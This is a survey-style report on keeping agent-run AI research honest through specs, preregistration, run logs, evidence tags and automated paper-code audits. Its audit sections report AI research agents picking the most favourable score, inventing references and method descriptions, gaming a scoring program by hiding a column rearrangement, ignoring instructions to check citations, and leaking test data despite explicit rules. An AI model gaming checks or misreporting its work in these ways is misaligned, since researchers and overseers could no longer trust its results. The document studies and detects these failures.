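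Grabowski calls drift under this system "a structural impossibility", which is too strong, since code's behavior can change without any change to its imports. The only reported trial is also small. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes building a number-guessing game by hand with help from AI models. The game passed all 43 tests and the structural checks. A reviewer model then compared the project with its written goal and found three gaps. No test would have failed if the game had saved data between runs or if it had used the network, and the contract omitted some behavior that the goal promised. Two revisions closed these gaps and a fourth that the reviewer found later.

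Agents then built the game twice more from the same goal, and the reviewer found no gaps in either version. The reviewer was the same model that had written the specs and code, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Grabowski did not build a version without the engine for comparison, so the trial can't show whether the engine prevents drift. It does show that a project can pass its tests and match its declared structure without meeting its goal.

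There is little evidence for the wider practice either. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found spec files in more than 73,000 public repositories but no earlier study that broadly examined the practice. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites controlled studies in which specs refined by people reduced errors in generated code by up to 50%, but it describes this research as nascent.

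### Specs and checks in the LoopTitan study

*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used binding specs in a substantial research project on mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Some recent designs run the same layers more than once, and their developers report better results. Tian and colleagues tested whether the repetition itself helps and found that it contributes almost nothing. Most of the gain came from other changes to the design.

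Although this is not alignment research, it also requires fair comparisons. To test the repetition, the researchers had to compare models that were otherwise identical. Agents wrote the code, reviewed changes and ran the experiments, producing 482 run records in 12 studies over 36 days. Researchers wrote or approved a spec for each study. The table lists what a spec contained, with a possible example of each item for the sycophancy experiment.

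| Item in the spec | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The compared models and their only differences | The model before and after training with method M |
| Shared settings, each with a reason | The same 500 prompts and scoring script, so that the two rates are comparable |
| Settings that may vary, each with a rule | The agent may process fewer dialogues at a time but must use all of them |
| Criteria for an answer | M works if the rate falls by at least 5 percentage points |
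| Computing budget | 200 GPU hours |

The researchers made four decisions themselves unless they delegated them: whether to approve new work or a change to what a study compared, held fixed or allowed to vary; whether to merge a code change; whether to approve a batch of runs that would exceed the budget; and when a study was finished. An agent could merge a change only if the researchers had delegated merging, a review had passed the latest commit, and the change did not touch the configurations, data, evaluation or rules. At each of the four decisions, and whenever it could not follow the spec, the agent had to stop and present its evidence, at most three options and a recommendation.

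Code enforced some of these limits. A guard rejected changes to files outside the scope of a task. A checker compared each run with the spec. It relied on the configuration, commit and hashes that the run had recorded, never on the agent's own report. It listed undeclared differences between runs, shared settings that a run had violated or failed to record, and planned models that had no run.

For other limits, the researchers relied on agents to follow written rules. The checker could report a violation but not stop the run. The rules required the agent to check the configurations before requesting GPUs, check again after launch, and stop any run that broke the spec. An agent that ignored these rules could have let a bad run continue, though someone could still have found the violation later in the run's record. Another rule allowed agents to repeat a run only after an infrastructure failure,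 never because the result looked wrong. The published record includes 31 failed or killed runs.

In 11 of the 12 studies, the team also registered predictions before seeing the results. For a study of network shape, it published the spec and four predictions at 10:28 UTC on November 3, 2026. By 13:42, all eight runs had started and the checker had compared them with the spec. The checker found no deviation, and the runs used 315 of the 640 budgeted GPU hours.

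In this study, Tian and colleagues made five predictions about a setting that halves the contribution of certain layers. They registered three of the five after the first results, but before the runs that tested them. Of the five predictions, three held, one held in part and one failed. They predicted that the setting would lower prediction error by more than 2 units, where one unit is a thousandth of a bit per byte of text, or about 0.1% of the total error. The error fell by 4.0 units with one random seed, but by an average of only 1.4 over three seeds, which is within the noise.

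The failed prediction also looks different with more data. The team had predicted that one component of the setting would change the error by no more than 2 units. The measured change was 2.3, but it was only 0.3 against the average of three baseline runs. The 2-unit threshold came from an earlier version of the code and was too small to distinguish a real change from noise in single runs. Registering the threshold prevented anyone from changing it afterward but didn't ensure that it was well chosen.

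The LoopTitan record is good evidence that a team can work with agents this way at a reasonable pace. Tian and colleagues ran no comparable studies without specs, so the record can't show how many errors the procedure prevented.

### What registering a prediction prevents

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends it for experiments that use AI models as subjects, which would include a sycophancy test.

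The main purpose is to stop researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the result and then presenting it as a prediction. Suppose method M has no effect, but the team looks at 20 types of question and finds an improvement on medical ones. If each type has an independent 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance of at least one such improvement is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the team names a single type in advance, the chance is 5%. The report "M reduces sycophancy on medical questions" would match the code, and the result would reproduce, whether the team picked medical questions in advance or afterward, but the result would be much weaker evidence if they picked afterward.

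Experiments on AI models involve many choices that can change the result. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices to test whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect.

Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions of an experiment and report one. The argument answers researchers who doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting, because the code doesn't show how many versions the team tried.

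Most of the evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people. Vaccaro cites findings that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

A team can still cheat by trying many versions privately and then registering the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and whether those results shaped the hypothesis. Complete run logs would make a false answer harder to hide. If the log of run 12 records a commit that already contains the prediction, the team wrote the prediction before run 12, though possibly after run 11.

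Registration only records what the team predicted. It does not prevent or reveal errors such as a contaminated test file or a training script that omits half of the data, so someone still has to check that the experiment tested that prediction and that the report describes the same one.

### A hundred hypotheses in one log

An agent working for weeks must also keep track of everything it has already tried. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent try to improve an unusual image-recognition network. The agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses in about ten weeks and used around 2,400 GPU hours.

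The agent changed one thing at a time. Before each run, it recorded its motivation, any relevant literature, the exact change and the computing budget in a research log. After the run, it added the result and a short interpretation. If the network had improved, the agent committed the change as the new baseline. Otherwise, it reverted the code and kept only the log entry.

This rule produces a clear history of the successful changes, with one commit for each accepted hypothesis. But the agent rejected well over half of its hypotheses, and these are harder to check because a reader has a description of each rejected change but no commit to rerun. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the commit for every run, whatever its result.

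The log grew too long for the agent to attend to all of it. Safdar and Saadeldin had the agent write a short summary of what it had learned, update it periodically, and read it with the full log at the start of each session. They report that the agent's later proposals were more coherent, but they changed other instructions at about the same time and give no measurement of the summary's effect. They also briefly dropped the fixed format for log entries to save tokens, and report that the agent's decisions got worse.

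A summary can also go out of date. Some of the agent's early findings held only for the small network and dataset on which it had tested them. For example, mixing pairs of images during training lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the first dataset but raised it by 0.77 points on a harder one with a larger network. The agent carried its old settings over and needed several experiments to correct them. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the main findings when those conditions change.

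The log also could not make up for a weak test. Late in the first phase, accepted changes improved accuracy by only 0.17 points on average. The agent never chose to repeat runs with different seeds, although its instructions suggested it. Some of the small improvements may therefore have been due to chance, as the LoopTitan results illustrate.

### Changing a spec during a study

If the spec turns out to be wrong or impossible to follow, the team has to change it and record what they changed and why.

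Grabowski's engine keeps the last accepted version of every spec and shows each change beside the old text. A change that could break something other parts rely on stays pending until a person accepts it, and the affected parts can't count as verified until then. Test results from before a change don't count as evidence for the new version. The engine is designed to be cautious. It can't distinguish a rewording from a new guarantee, so it flagged a breaking change when a model shortened one spec from 55 lines to 50 without changing its substance.

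The engine allows temporary exceptions through waivers. An agent can request a waiver and give a reason, but only a person can grant it, with a named owner and an expiry date. Once the waiver expires, the engine blocks further work until someone renews it or fixes the problem.

In research, the team must also find every result that the change affects. Barnes gives the example of a project in which step 8 uses data from step 2. An agent modifies the step 2 script without telling the researcher, and the step 8 result is now out of date although nobody has touched it. An amendment should therefore list the affected runs. For the damaged test file in the invented example, the record might look like this:

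| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old version | Test on the 500 prompts in the original file, with its hash and the spec's commit |
| New version | Test on 500 newly written prompts, with the new file's hash |
| Reason | The original file is damaged |
| Alternatives | Take prompts from the public collection; rejected because some also appear in the training data |
| Results already seen | The sycophancy rate before training, from run 2 |
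| Runs affected | Run 2, which the agent must repeat with the new file |
| Approval | Name of the researcher and date |

Without the list of affected runs, the team might compare a rate from the old prompts with a rate from the new ones in its report. The list of results already seen helps a reader judge whether the prediction still counts as made in advance. If the team had seen M fail and then removed the hardest prompts, the new result would be exploratory, and the team would need fresh prompts to test it properly.

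Vaccaro's template lets researchers plan for some changes by registering a rule such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, add 500 tokens of context". The agent can then adapt without inventing a reason afterward. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose and justify unplanned changes.

### Leaving room for exploration

Researchers may object that binding specs discourage discovery, since some important findings about AI models came from behavior that nobody had planned to study. Vaccaro accepts this concern but replies that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. They can report a surprising result as a surprise, then register it as a prediction and test it in a new experiment. Tian and colleagues added three predictions after their first results, which shows that this can happen within one study.

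A single run by Safdar and Saadeldin suggests that the rule for accepting changes can restrict exploration more than the requirement to write them down. Their agent kept only changes that immediately improved the current best network, so it could not combine two ideas that failed separately or develop a weaker design until it outperformed that network. Near the end, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different approach and then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest, but haven't tested, reserving some experiments for bold ideas and developing several designs in parallel. A team could do both and still record every hypothesis before its run.

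Detailed plans take time to write, and researchers may have to report an analysis they no longer think is the best one. Approvals can also delay the work. Three of Grabowski's agent runs ended with two, nine and six items waiting for a person. A team can reduce this burden by letting agents explore freely within a budget and requiring a binding spec only for experiments that will support a claim.

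### Records that help both agents and readers

In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) argues that the practices that make research reproducible also help agents work well. An agent lacks the author's background knowledge, as does a researcher repeating the work years later. Both benefit from clear instructions, tests, an orderly folder structure, a commit history that explains changes, and a record of decisions and their reasons. As with trace links, agents make these records less work to keep and useful sooner.

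Barba cites an analysis of more than 2,500 instruction files on GitHub that looked for what makes them useful to agents. Effective files covered six areas. By Barba's count, four of these closely match long-standing advice on reproducible research (how to run the code, testing, project structure and version control), and the other two, code style and limits on what the agent may touch, partly match it. This supports the idea that agents and people reproducing research have overlapping needs, but it doesn't measure whether repositories that suit agents are easier to reproduce.

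An agent works best with a short, current account of the project, while someone checking a claim may need the failed runs, old specs and abandoned hypotheses. Barba thinks the full transcript of an agent session is not worth keeping, because the decisions and tests in the repository are the record that matters. Barnes recommends publishing the transcripts so that later researchers can look for mistaken instructions. The case for keeping transcripts is stronger in alignment research, because a transcript may be the only evidence that an agent tried other versions before the one in the report. Safdar and Saadeldin's arrangement of a full log and a short summary could give the agent a short account and preserve the full record for checking, provided that someone keeps the summary correct.

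Barba also warns that researchers may accept an agent's tests and decision records without understanding them. If the same agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, all three may contain the same mistake. A researcher therefore still has to read the spec and check that it describes the experiment they meant to run.

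## Recording the evidence for each claim as a paper is written

A team can write its spec in advance, log every run and still publish the wrong number. In the invented example, the paper could report the 25% from run 9 instead of the 31% from run 12. An auditor could search for the source of each number after the agent finishes the paper. Alternatively, the agent can record the source as it writes each sentence, so that a program can check each number against its source before anyone reads the paper.

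### Four types of claim

In *ScientistOne*, Google researchers Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim in a research paper must be traceable to a source through recorded steps. The researchers name four types of claim.

| Type of claim | Evidence it needs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A real publication whose content fits the description | "Earlier work found that models give way to users" leads to a paper that found this |
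| Number | A recorded output, such as a line in a log | "25%" leads to the results of a run |
| Method | The code that implements it | "We trained on both halves of the dialogues" leads to the training script |
| Conclusion | The numbers and methods it follows from | "M reduces sycophancy" leads to both rates and the training script |

The list leaves out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, which are harder to check automatically.

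In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) later divided the requirement into completeness, meaning that every claim has a recorded chain of evidence, and correctness, meaning that the chain supports the claim. A program can check completeness fairly easily, but correctness is harder to check because a claim's chain may lead to a real log line about a different experiment.

### Writing with evidence tags

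ScientistOne is a research system that Meng and colleagues designed to meet this standard. It reads the literature, develops a solution to a given problem, tests it and writes a paper. The writing stage has six steps:

1. A language model drafts an outline in which every factual statement carries a tag. The tag names a source, such as a log line, an entry in a score file or a citation.
2. A program checks the tags. The main score must match the score of the best run, every source must exist, and a baseline that doesn't come from the literature review must carry the label "estimated".
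3. A language model acts as a critic and looks for problems that the program can't detect, including contradictions, overstated results, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
4. A model rewrites the outline to fix both sets of problems, and drops or softens unsupported statements. Steps 2 to 4 run for up to two rounds. If too few statements have support after that, ScientistOne abandons the paper.
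5. A model writes the paper from the outline, one section at a time, and again tags each sentence that contains a number or citation.
6. A claim verifier checks the full draft, because turning an outline into prose can introduce new errors. A model then corrects or removes the sentences that failed.

The verifier checks each type of evidence differently. It compares each number in the paper with the number in the tagged source. For a citation, a language model judges whether the cited work's abstract supports the sentence. For a method, the verifier looks for similar wording in the tagged part of the experiment log. This last check is weaker than the standard, which requires a link from the method description to the code.

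ScientistOne removes the tags from the final text, so a reader who wants to trace a number needs the tagged draft as well as the paper.

### A number can match and still be wrong

Meng and colleagues define the claim provenance rate as the share of numerical claims that match their tagged log line. The verifier extracted 639 such claims from 15 papers, and 627 (98.1%) matched to within 5%. Most of the 12 failures were extraction mistakes, such as treating the "80GB" in a description of a graphics card as an experimental result. The researchers found at most four real mismatches.

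This result is good evidence of completeness but weaker evidence of correctness. Suppose the sentence "Method M cuts the sycophancy rate to 25%" carries a tag for the log line of run 9. The claim passes because the line contains 25%, but this comparison would not reveal that run 9 used the faulty scoring script.

The check in step 2 might not help either. It requires the main score to come from the best run, and a lower sycophancy rate is better, so a program would choose the 25% from run 9 over the correct 31% from run 12. ScientistOne avoids this problem because its scoring program stays the same throughout a task.

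The 5% tolerance can let other errors pass. For a logged value of 25%, the verifier accepts anything from 23.75% to 26.25%. It also searches up to three lines before and after the tagged line. If the log lists a comparison model at 26% next to method M at 25%, both results would pass even if they were swapped in the paper.

Swaps like this are common in papers by other research agents. *Beyond fabrication* examined 53 numbers that lacked proper support and found 47 of them in the agent's files, recorded for something else. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. A check that searched the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

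A tag is more useful than such a search because the writer has to name one line that a person can open and read. As with any trace link, someone still has to check that the line and the sentence describe the same quantity.

It also matters who wrote the log. The tags lead to `experimental_log.md`, and the agent that develops the solution keeps an experimental log as it works. Meng and Pfister instead describe a read-only record of raw scoring output, which would be stronger evidence. *Beyond fabrication* excludes agents' notes from its evidence because an agent can write down a number that no experiment produced.

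### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four open-source research systems: AI-Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud providers. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every problem had a fixed scoring program, which made it possible to rerun a submitted solution and compare the result with the one reported in the paper.

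The audit consisted of rerunning the code to check the main score, looking for code that broke the rules of the task, searching scholarly databases for every reference, and having a language model compare the method section with the code.

| System | Main score reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
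| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column covers only 12 papers per system because the score on one of the problems depends on the speed of the hardware.

AutoResearchClaw had the worst match between methods and code because of its design. It writes code in stages 10 to 13 of its 23 stages and writes the paper in stages 16 to 23. The writing agent received information about the experiments but never saw how the program worked, so it invented names and descriptions for the method. One paper described a system called STAR that saved time by estimating costs instead of simulating them, but the code made no such estimates and ran the full simulation at every step. The paper's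 score of 3,311 was only about 3% above the average rerun score, so checking the score alone would have revealed little of this mismatch.

Four of AI-Scientist-v2's seven score failures occurred because it took the score from the wrong run. The writing model was given summaries from every stage of the search and sometimes picked a result from a program other than the submitted one. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a test of a modified version. In one of the four cases the reported score was worse than the real one, although Meng and colleagues describe this failure as choosing the most favorable score.

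Two other failures occurred because the audit had set an environment variable that stopped the submitted programs from tuning themselves. One program scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without it. The code was identical in both cases, so a commit identifier would not have explained the difference. A run log therefore also needs to record the environment.

Invented references mostly came from models that wrote them from memory. DeepScientist's agent was instructed to look up its citations but did not do so in any of the 15 runs. ScientistOne and AI-Scientist-v2 retrieve references from a database and had no invented ones. This check covers only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

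Across all the papers, 13 reported a main score that simply differed from the rerun. Nine of these scores were off by no more than 5%, always in the paper's favor, so a 5% tolerance like the one in ScientistOne's claim verifier would have accepted them.

### Where ScientistOne failed

ScientistOne's only mismatch between method and code was in a paper on copying data between clouds. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that never called a language model. Meng and colleagues attribute the false description to the paper writer but don't explain how it got past the verifier.

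The verifier's rule for methods may explain this. ScientistOne uses language models to search for a solution, so its log may well contain similar wording even when the resulting program contains no language model. Comparing the sentence with the code would have exposed the error.

The record of this failure is unclear. The appendix attributes the phrase "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" to an AI-Researcher paper on the same problem. Meng and Pfister mention it only as a failure of the other systems. Either two systems made the same false claim or one of the attributions is wrong.

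ScientistOne also broke the rules in one paper that the audit counted as clean. The task was to reorder the columns of a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. ScientistOne's program used a different column order for different blocks of rows, then changed the column names back, which hid the rearrangement. The scoring program checked only the number of rows and characters, so it missed this. The audit counted a violation only if at least three of five model judges flagged the code. One judge flagged ScientistOne's code and two flagged DeepScientist's, which used the same trick, while AI-Researcher's version received enough votes to count. The zeros for ScientistOne and DeepScientist in the table are therefore too low.

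On this task, the share of ScientistOne's candidate programs that gamed the score rose from about 0% with a budget of 100 evaluations to about 70% with 500. Evidence tags don't prevent this, because a program that games the score still produces a real log line and a reproducible number.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

ScientistOne's developers also designed the standard, ran the audit and adapted the competing systems. They disclose that they rewrote AI-Scientist-v2's goals and added the scoring program to its starting code because the system is designed to train neural networks. AI-Scientist-v2 then used that program to tune its solutions, which accounts for most of its rule violations.

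They also added a step that selected the highest-scoring program for the audit, while each paper described one selected by a language model. The two programs used different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the researchers did not regenerate the papers. They recommend leaving AI-Scientist-v2 out of the comparisons of rule-breaking and method descriptions. They consider its score results valid, but the mismatch may have affected those too.

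Packaging caused some of the failures. The benchmark expects a single file, but five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing during the rerun. The missing files are a problem for anyone who wants to reproduce the result, but they don't mean the original score was false.

People reviewed every problem that the audit flagged in scores, rules and references, but only a sample of its judgments about methods. They didn't systematically look for problems that the audit had missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher for every system. Meng and colleagues also didn't report results for ScientistOne without its claim verifier, so the audit can't show how much of the improvement came from the verifier. The finding that the other systems' failures had a common cause, a writer without access to the right evidence, is more reliable than the ranking.

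The verifier also does little to check general overstatement. ScientistOne wrote three papers on one problem, and an automated reviewer scored them 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues found that the rejected papers tended to use phrases such as "near-optimal", which contain no number to compare with a log, while the accepted papers made more careful claims from the same data. In alignment research, a similar claim would be "the model is now largely robust to pressure from users", which could influence a reader more than any number in the paper.

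The fixed scoring programs are probably the biggest difference from alignment research. An alignment team usually writes its own measure, and rerunning the code won't reveal a mistake in that measure. Meng and colleagues have published 21 of ScientistOne's papers with their code, so outsiders can check some of the results, but all 21 papers are about tasks with fixed scoring.

### Other ways to record the evidence

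Before ScientistOne, *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) proposed checking an agent's claimed results against MLflow, a tool that logs machine-learning runs. Later designs differ mainly in what they link together.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, built a workflow called Paper-replication for agents that reproduce published results without the original code. The agent lists the claims it will reproduce, called targets. For each target j, it must assemble an evidence bundle:

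Eⱼ = (ŷⱼ, Rⱼ, Pⱼ, Cⱼ, Gⱼ)

Here ŷⱼ is the agent's result and Rⱼ is the record of the run. Pⱼ links the result to the code, configuration, random seed and relevant passages of the paper. Cⱼ compares the result with the published one, and Gⱼ gives its place in the final report. The run record includes the command, any errors and hashes of the output files, and keeps failed and replaced runs. The agent has to write down its rule for accepting a match before it judges the result. It can't mark the project complete until every target has an accepted bundle.

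This covers more of the chain than a tag on a log line, because it also ties the run to the code and seed. In the invented example, Pⱼ for the 25% would contain the hash of the scoring script, so a reader could see that run 9 used an older version.

Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow in 12 runs on four papers, and the agents matched all 158 targets. A run counts as complete only when every target matches, and all 12 runs finished, so the match rate had to be 100%. The agent also chooses its own targets and acceptance rules, which varied between runs on the same paper. A team could reduce this problem by setting the targets and rules itself.

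*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the whole line of reasoning as a graph that leads from a problem to a gap in earlier work, then to a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. A language model checks the connections. In one run, it flagged a hypothesis about attention patterns because the gap was about overly complex classifiers. EviGraph then regenerated the hypothesis and everything that depended on it. If a repair creates more weak points or breaks a valid chain, the system reverts to an earlier version. It writes the paper only when every remaining claim has a complete chain.

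Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other systems on 45 research tasks, using the same language model for all three.

| System | Claims traceable to the research | Reported values that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

EviGraph had the best-supported claims, but most claims in its papers still couldn't be traced. Ren and colleagues explain that the model that extracted the claims also picked up broad and implicit statements, which makes the percentage lower than it would be for carefully selected claims. Even so, a complete graph evidently doesn't keep unsupported statements out of the prose. NanoResearch had the most accurate numbers but the least support for its claims, so accurate numbers don't imply well-supported claims. Ren and colleagues didn't test EviGraph's parts separately,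 so it is unclear whether the graph caused the improvement.

EviGraph runs its main experiments before it builds the graph, so its repair process may rewrite a hypothesis after the results are known, which preregistration is meant to prevent. A team using this design would need to keep a dated copy of the original hypothesis.

Exchangeable research packages record a project's history so that others can inspect it. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a program that exports a research session as a single file containing the conversation, the runs, each version of the results and any reviews. The file links each review to the exact version the reviewer saw and lists anything the sender left out.

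The developers tested the format on one small session with a planted error, a mean of 8 that should have been 7. A review caught the error, the agent corrected it, and the developers then made another change without a review. After export and import, the first version still had its failed review attached, the second had the later review, and the third had none. This would prevent a team from presenting an old approval as approval of a changed results file. But an ordinary folder with thorough documentation answered the same seven questions about the session, so the format isn't essential. No independent recipient took part in the test.

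*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package for agents. The package contains the scientific reasoning, the code with its specifications, a map of what the researchers tried, including failures, and the raw output behind each claim. In a test on five open-ended research tasks, records of failed attempts sped up later agents but could discourage a capable agent from trying something different. The test measured how useful the package was for further work and did not check whether its claims were correct.

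*Paper Pilot* (2026) lists what to record for every number, plot, table and claim, including the code version, a hash of the data, the seed and the logs. Its developers have not yet built a machine-readable format for these records or a program to check them.

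## Checking a finished paper against its repository

Many papers come without evidence tags or a dated spec. To check one, a reader must work out from the text and repository alone which code each sentence describes and whether the two agree. Researchers usually found mismatches only when they tried to reproduce a result, but language models can now search many papers for them. Most of the mismatches that the better models report are real, but these models miss many others.

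### What counts as a discrepancy

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task. It defines a paper-code discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method a paper describes and the one its code implements. The table lists the paper's three types of discrepancy, with possible examples from the invented sycophancy experiment and the number of real cases in the benchmark.

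| Type | Meaning | Invented example | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | The paper counts abandoned correct answers, but the script counts every changed answer | 51 |
| Paper omission | The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | The script discards the 50 longest test prompts | 29 |
| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | The script trains on only one half of the dialogues | 12 |

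The definition excludes ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine engineering details. The scoring script in the invented example, which miscounted unfinished answers, would therefore qualify only if the paper explained how to count them.

One real case concerns FiLM, a technique for adjusting the internal features of a neural network. The paper gives the adjustment as

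f̃ = σ ⊙ f + μ

where f is the original feature, σ scales it, μ shifts it, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Two small networks compute σ and μ, and the paper puts no limit on their values. The code passes both through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program can therefore only shrink a feature and shift it upward. If a feature is 2, the paper's formula with σ = 3 and μ = −1 gives 5, but the code can't produce anything above 3. Baumgärtner and Gurevych label this a paper omission because the paper never mentions the sigmoid, though one could also call it a difference.

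The real cases came from GitHub issues and from papers that report attempts to reproduce earlier work. After screening by models and by hand, 92 discrepancies from 72 papers remained. Someone had already noticed each of these, so the set may lack the subtlest ones. To get more cases and cover fields such as physics, the researchers had GPT-5 make small changes to the code of 204 other papers, which added 543 synthetic discrepancies.

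### What the models missed

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7% recall).

Precision was much higher. The researchers checked 224 discrepancies that the models reported in 20 papers and that were not in the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in 94.1% of its reports and GPT-5 in 85.7%, so the benchmark's list was far from complete. Adding the important new finds brought the total for the 20 papers to 129 known discrepancies, an average of more than six per paper. The researchers had, however, chosen papers that already had at least one. GPT-5 had found 66 of the 129 and made nine false reports.

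Paper omissions were the hardest to find. Across real and synthetic cases, GPT-5 found 70% of code omissions and 68% of differences, but only 52% of paper omissions. An auditor can use a paper as a checklist for the code, because every step it describes should appear there, but can't use the code as a checklist for the paper, because code contains many details that no paper would mention. To notice that a script discards the 50 longest prompts, an auditor has to pick out that line from all the other undocumented ones and recognize that it matters.

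Long inputs also made the task harder. GPT-5's recall was 77.5% when the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt and 50.7% when it came after the first 131,000. This is a concern for agent-run projects, which accumulate files quickly.

### Searching from the code to the paper

Newer models have superseded all of these, and better search methods have raised recall further. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the same 92 real cases, and a single agent found 58.7% of them. That figure isn't strictly comparable with 46.7%, because a different model judged the matches.

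Liu and colleagues argue that a single agent tends to take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, so it rarely finds what the paper leaves out. Their system, Dude, searches in both directions. One agent extracts claims from the paper, and another looks for the code that implements them. A third then picks out notable steps in the code, and a fourth looks for them in the paper.

| Setup with GPT-5.4 | Recall | Precision |
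|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Simply adding agents raised recall but produced many false reports, for two reasons. Papers describe methods briefly, so an agent may assume one implementation and report a discrepancy when the code uses another valid one. Agents that start from the code also tend to report trivial details as omissions.

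Dude deals with the first problem by having the agent that reads the paper check each objection against the text, for up to two rounds. For the second, it filters code details by their relevance to the paper. For example, storing numbers in fewer bits is essential to a paper about compressing models but hardly matters in a paper about a new classifier. Without this filter, precision fell to 74.3%.

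Dude's largest average gain across the four models Liu and colleagues tried was 28.5 percentage points, on paper omissions. On 20 recent conference papers, it reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while a single agent reported 29 and 3. Nobody has a complete list of the discrepancies in those papers, so the test doesn't measure recall.

Dude still missed 18 of the 92 known cases, a recall of 80.4%. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the full comparison on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models have since overtaken both. Today's best recall is probably higher than 80.4%, and the 46.7% figure is mainly of historical interest.

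### An audit of 188 agent-written repositories

The real cases in SciCoQA come from published papers and reproduction attempts, so they don't show how often agents' own reports depart from their code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. The system takes a published AI paper, reproduces its main result and then repeatedly changes the code to improve the score, which takes about five hours per paper (Li, Shao and colleagues, *AutoSOTA*, 2026).

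Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of the 188 repositories. A dataset or trained model was unavailable for 79 of them, the source code was missing for 10, and there was no report for 3. They classed all 92 as unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

Of the 96 audited repositories, 28 (29%) had at least one inconsistency that a reader could find without running the code. The share among all 188 could be anywhere from 15%, if every unaudited repository is consistent, to 64%, if none is. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, claims with missing records had drifted more often than other claims, so it would be unwise to assume the lower figure.

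| Inconsistency | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code's main steps differ substantially from the description | 10 |
| Test data or answers influenced training, tuning or the choice of random seed | 7 |
| The code ignores or replaces the reported settings | 4 |
| A described method is missing from the code | 4 |
| A component exists but never takes effect | 1 |
| A result is typed into the code instead of computed | 1 |
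| The code uses made-up data or a small subset in place of the stated dataset | 0 |
| Other problems, such as missing dependencies or undocumented settings | 6 |

The named categories contain only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories was included solely because of an "other" problem. Some "other" problems, such as a missing dependency, make a result harder to reproduce without making any statement in the report false.

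The seven cases of leaked test data occurred even though AutoSOTA has a rule against using test data in training. Its instructions call such rules absolute prohibitions. The agent must check each proposed change against them before trying it, but the same agent is also trying to raise the score. Li and colleagues report that they added the rules because invalid shortcuts were more frequent in early experiments than they had expected.

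### Static and dynamic checks

Shen and colleagues established these counts by hand and used them to test an automated auditor, ReAgent. Its static stage has four steps:

1. ReAgent extracts the claims from the report. For each one, it records the components, dataset, settings, metric and reported result.
2. It reads the README, configuration files and main scripts to learn how the project runs, and then the code that the claims concern.
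3. It links each claim to the code that should implement it and looks for missing parts and conflicting settings.
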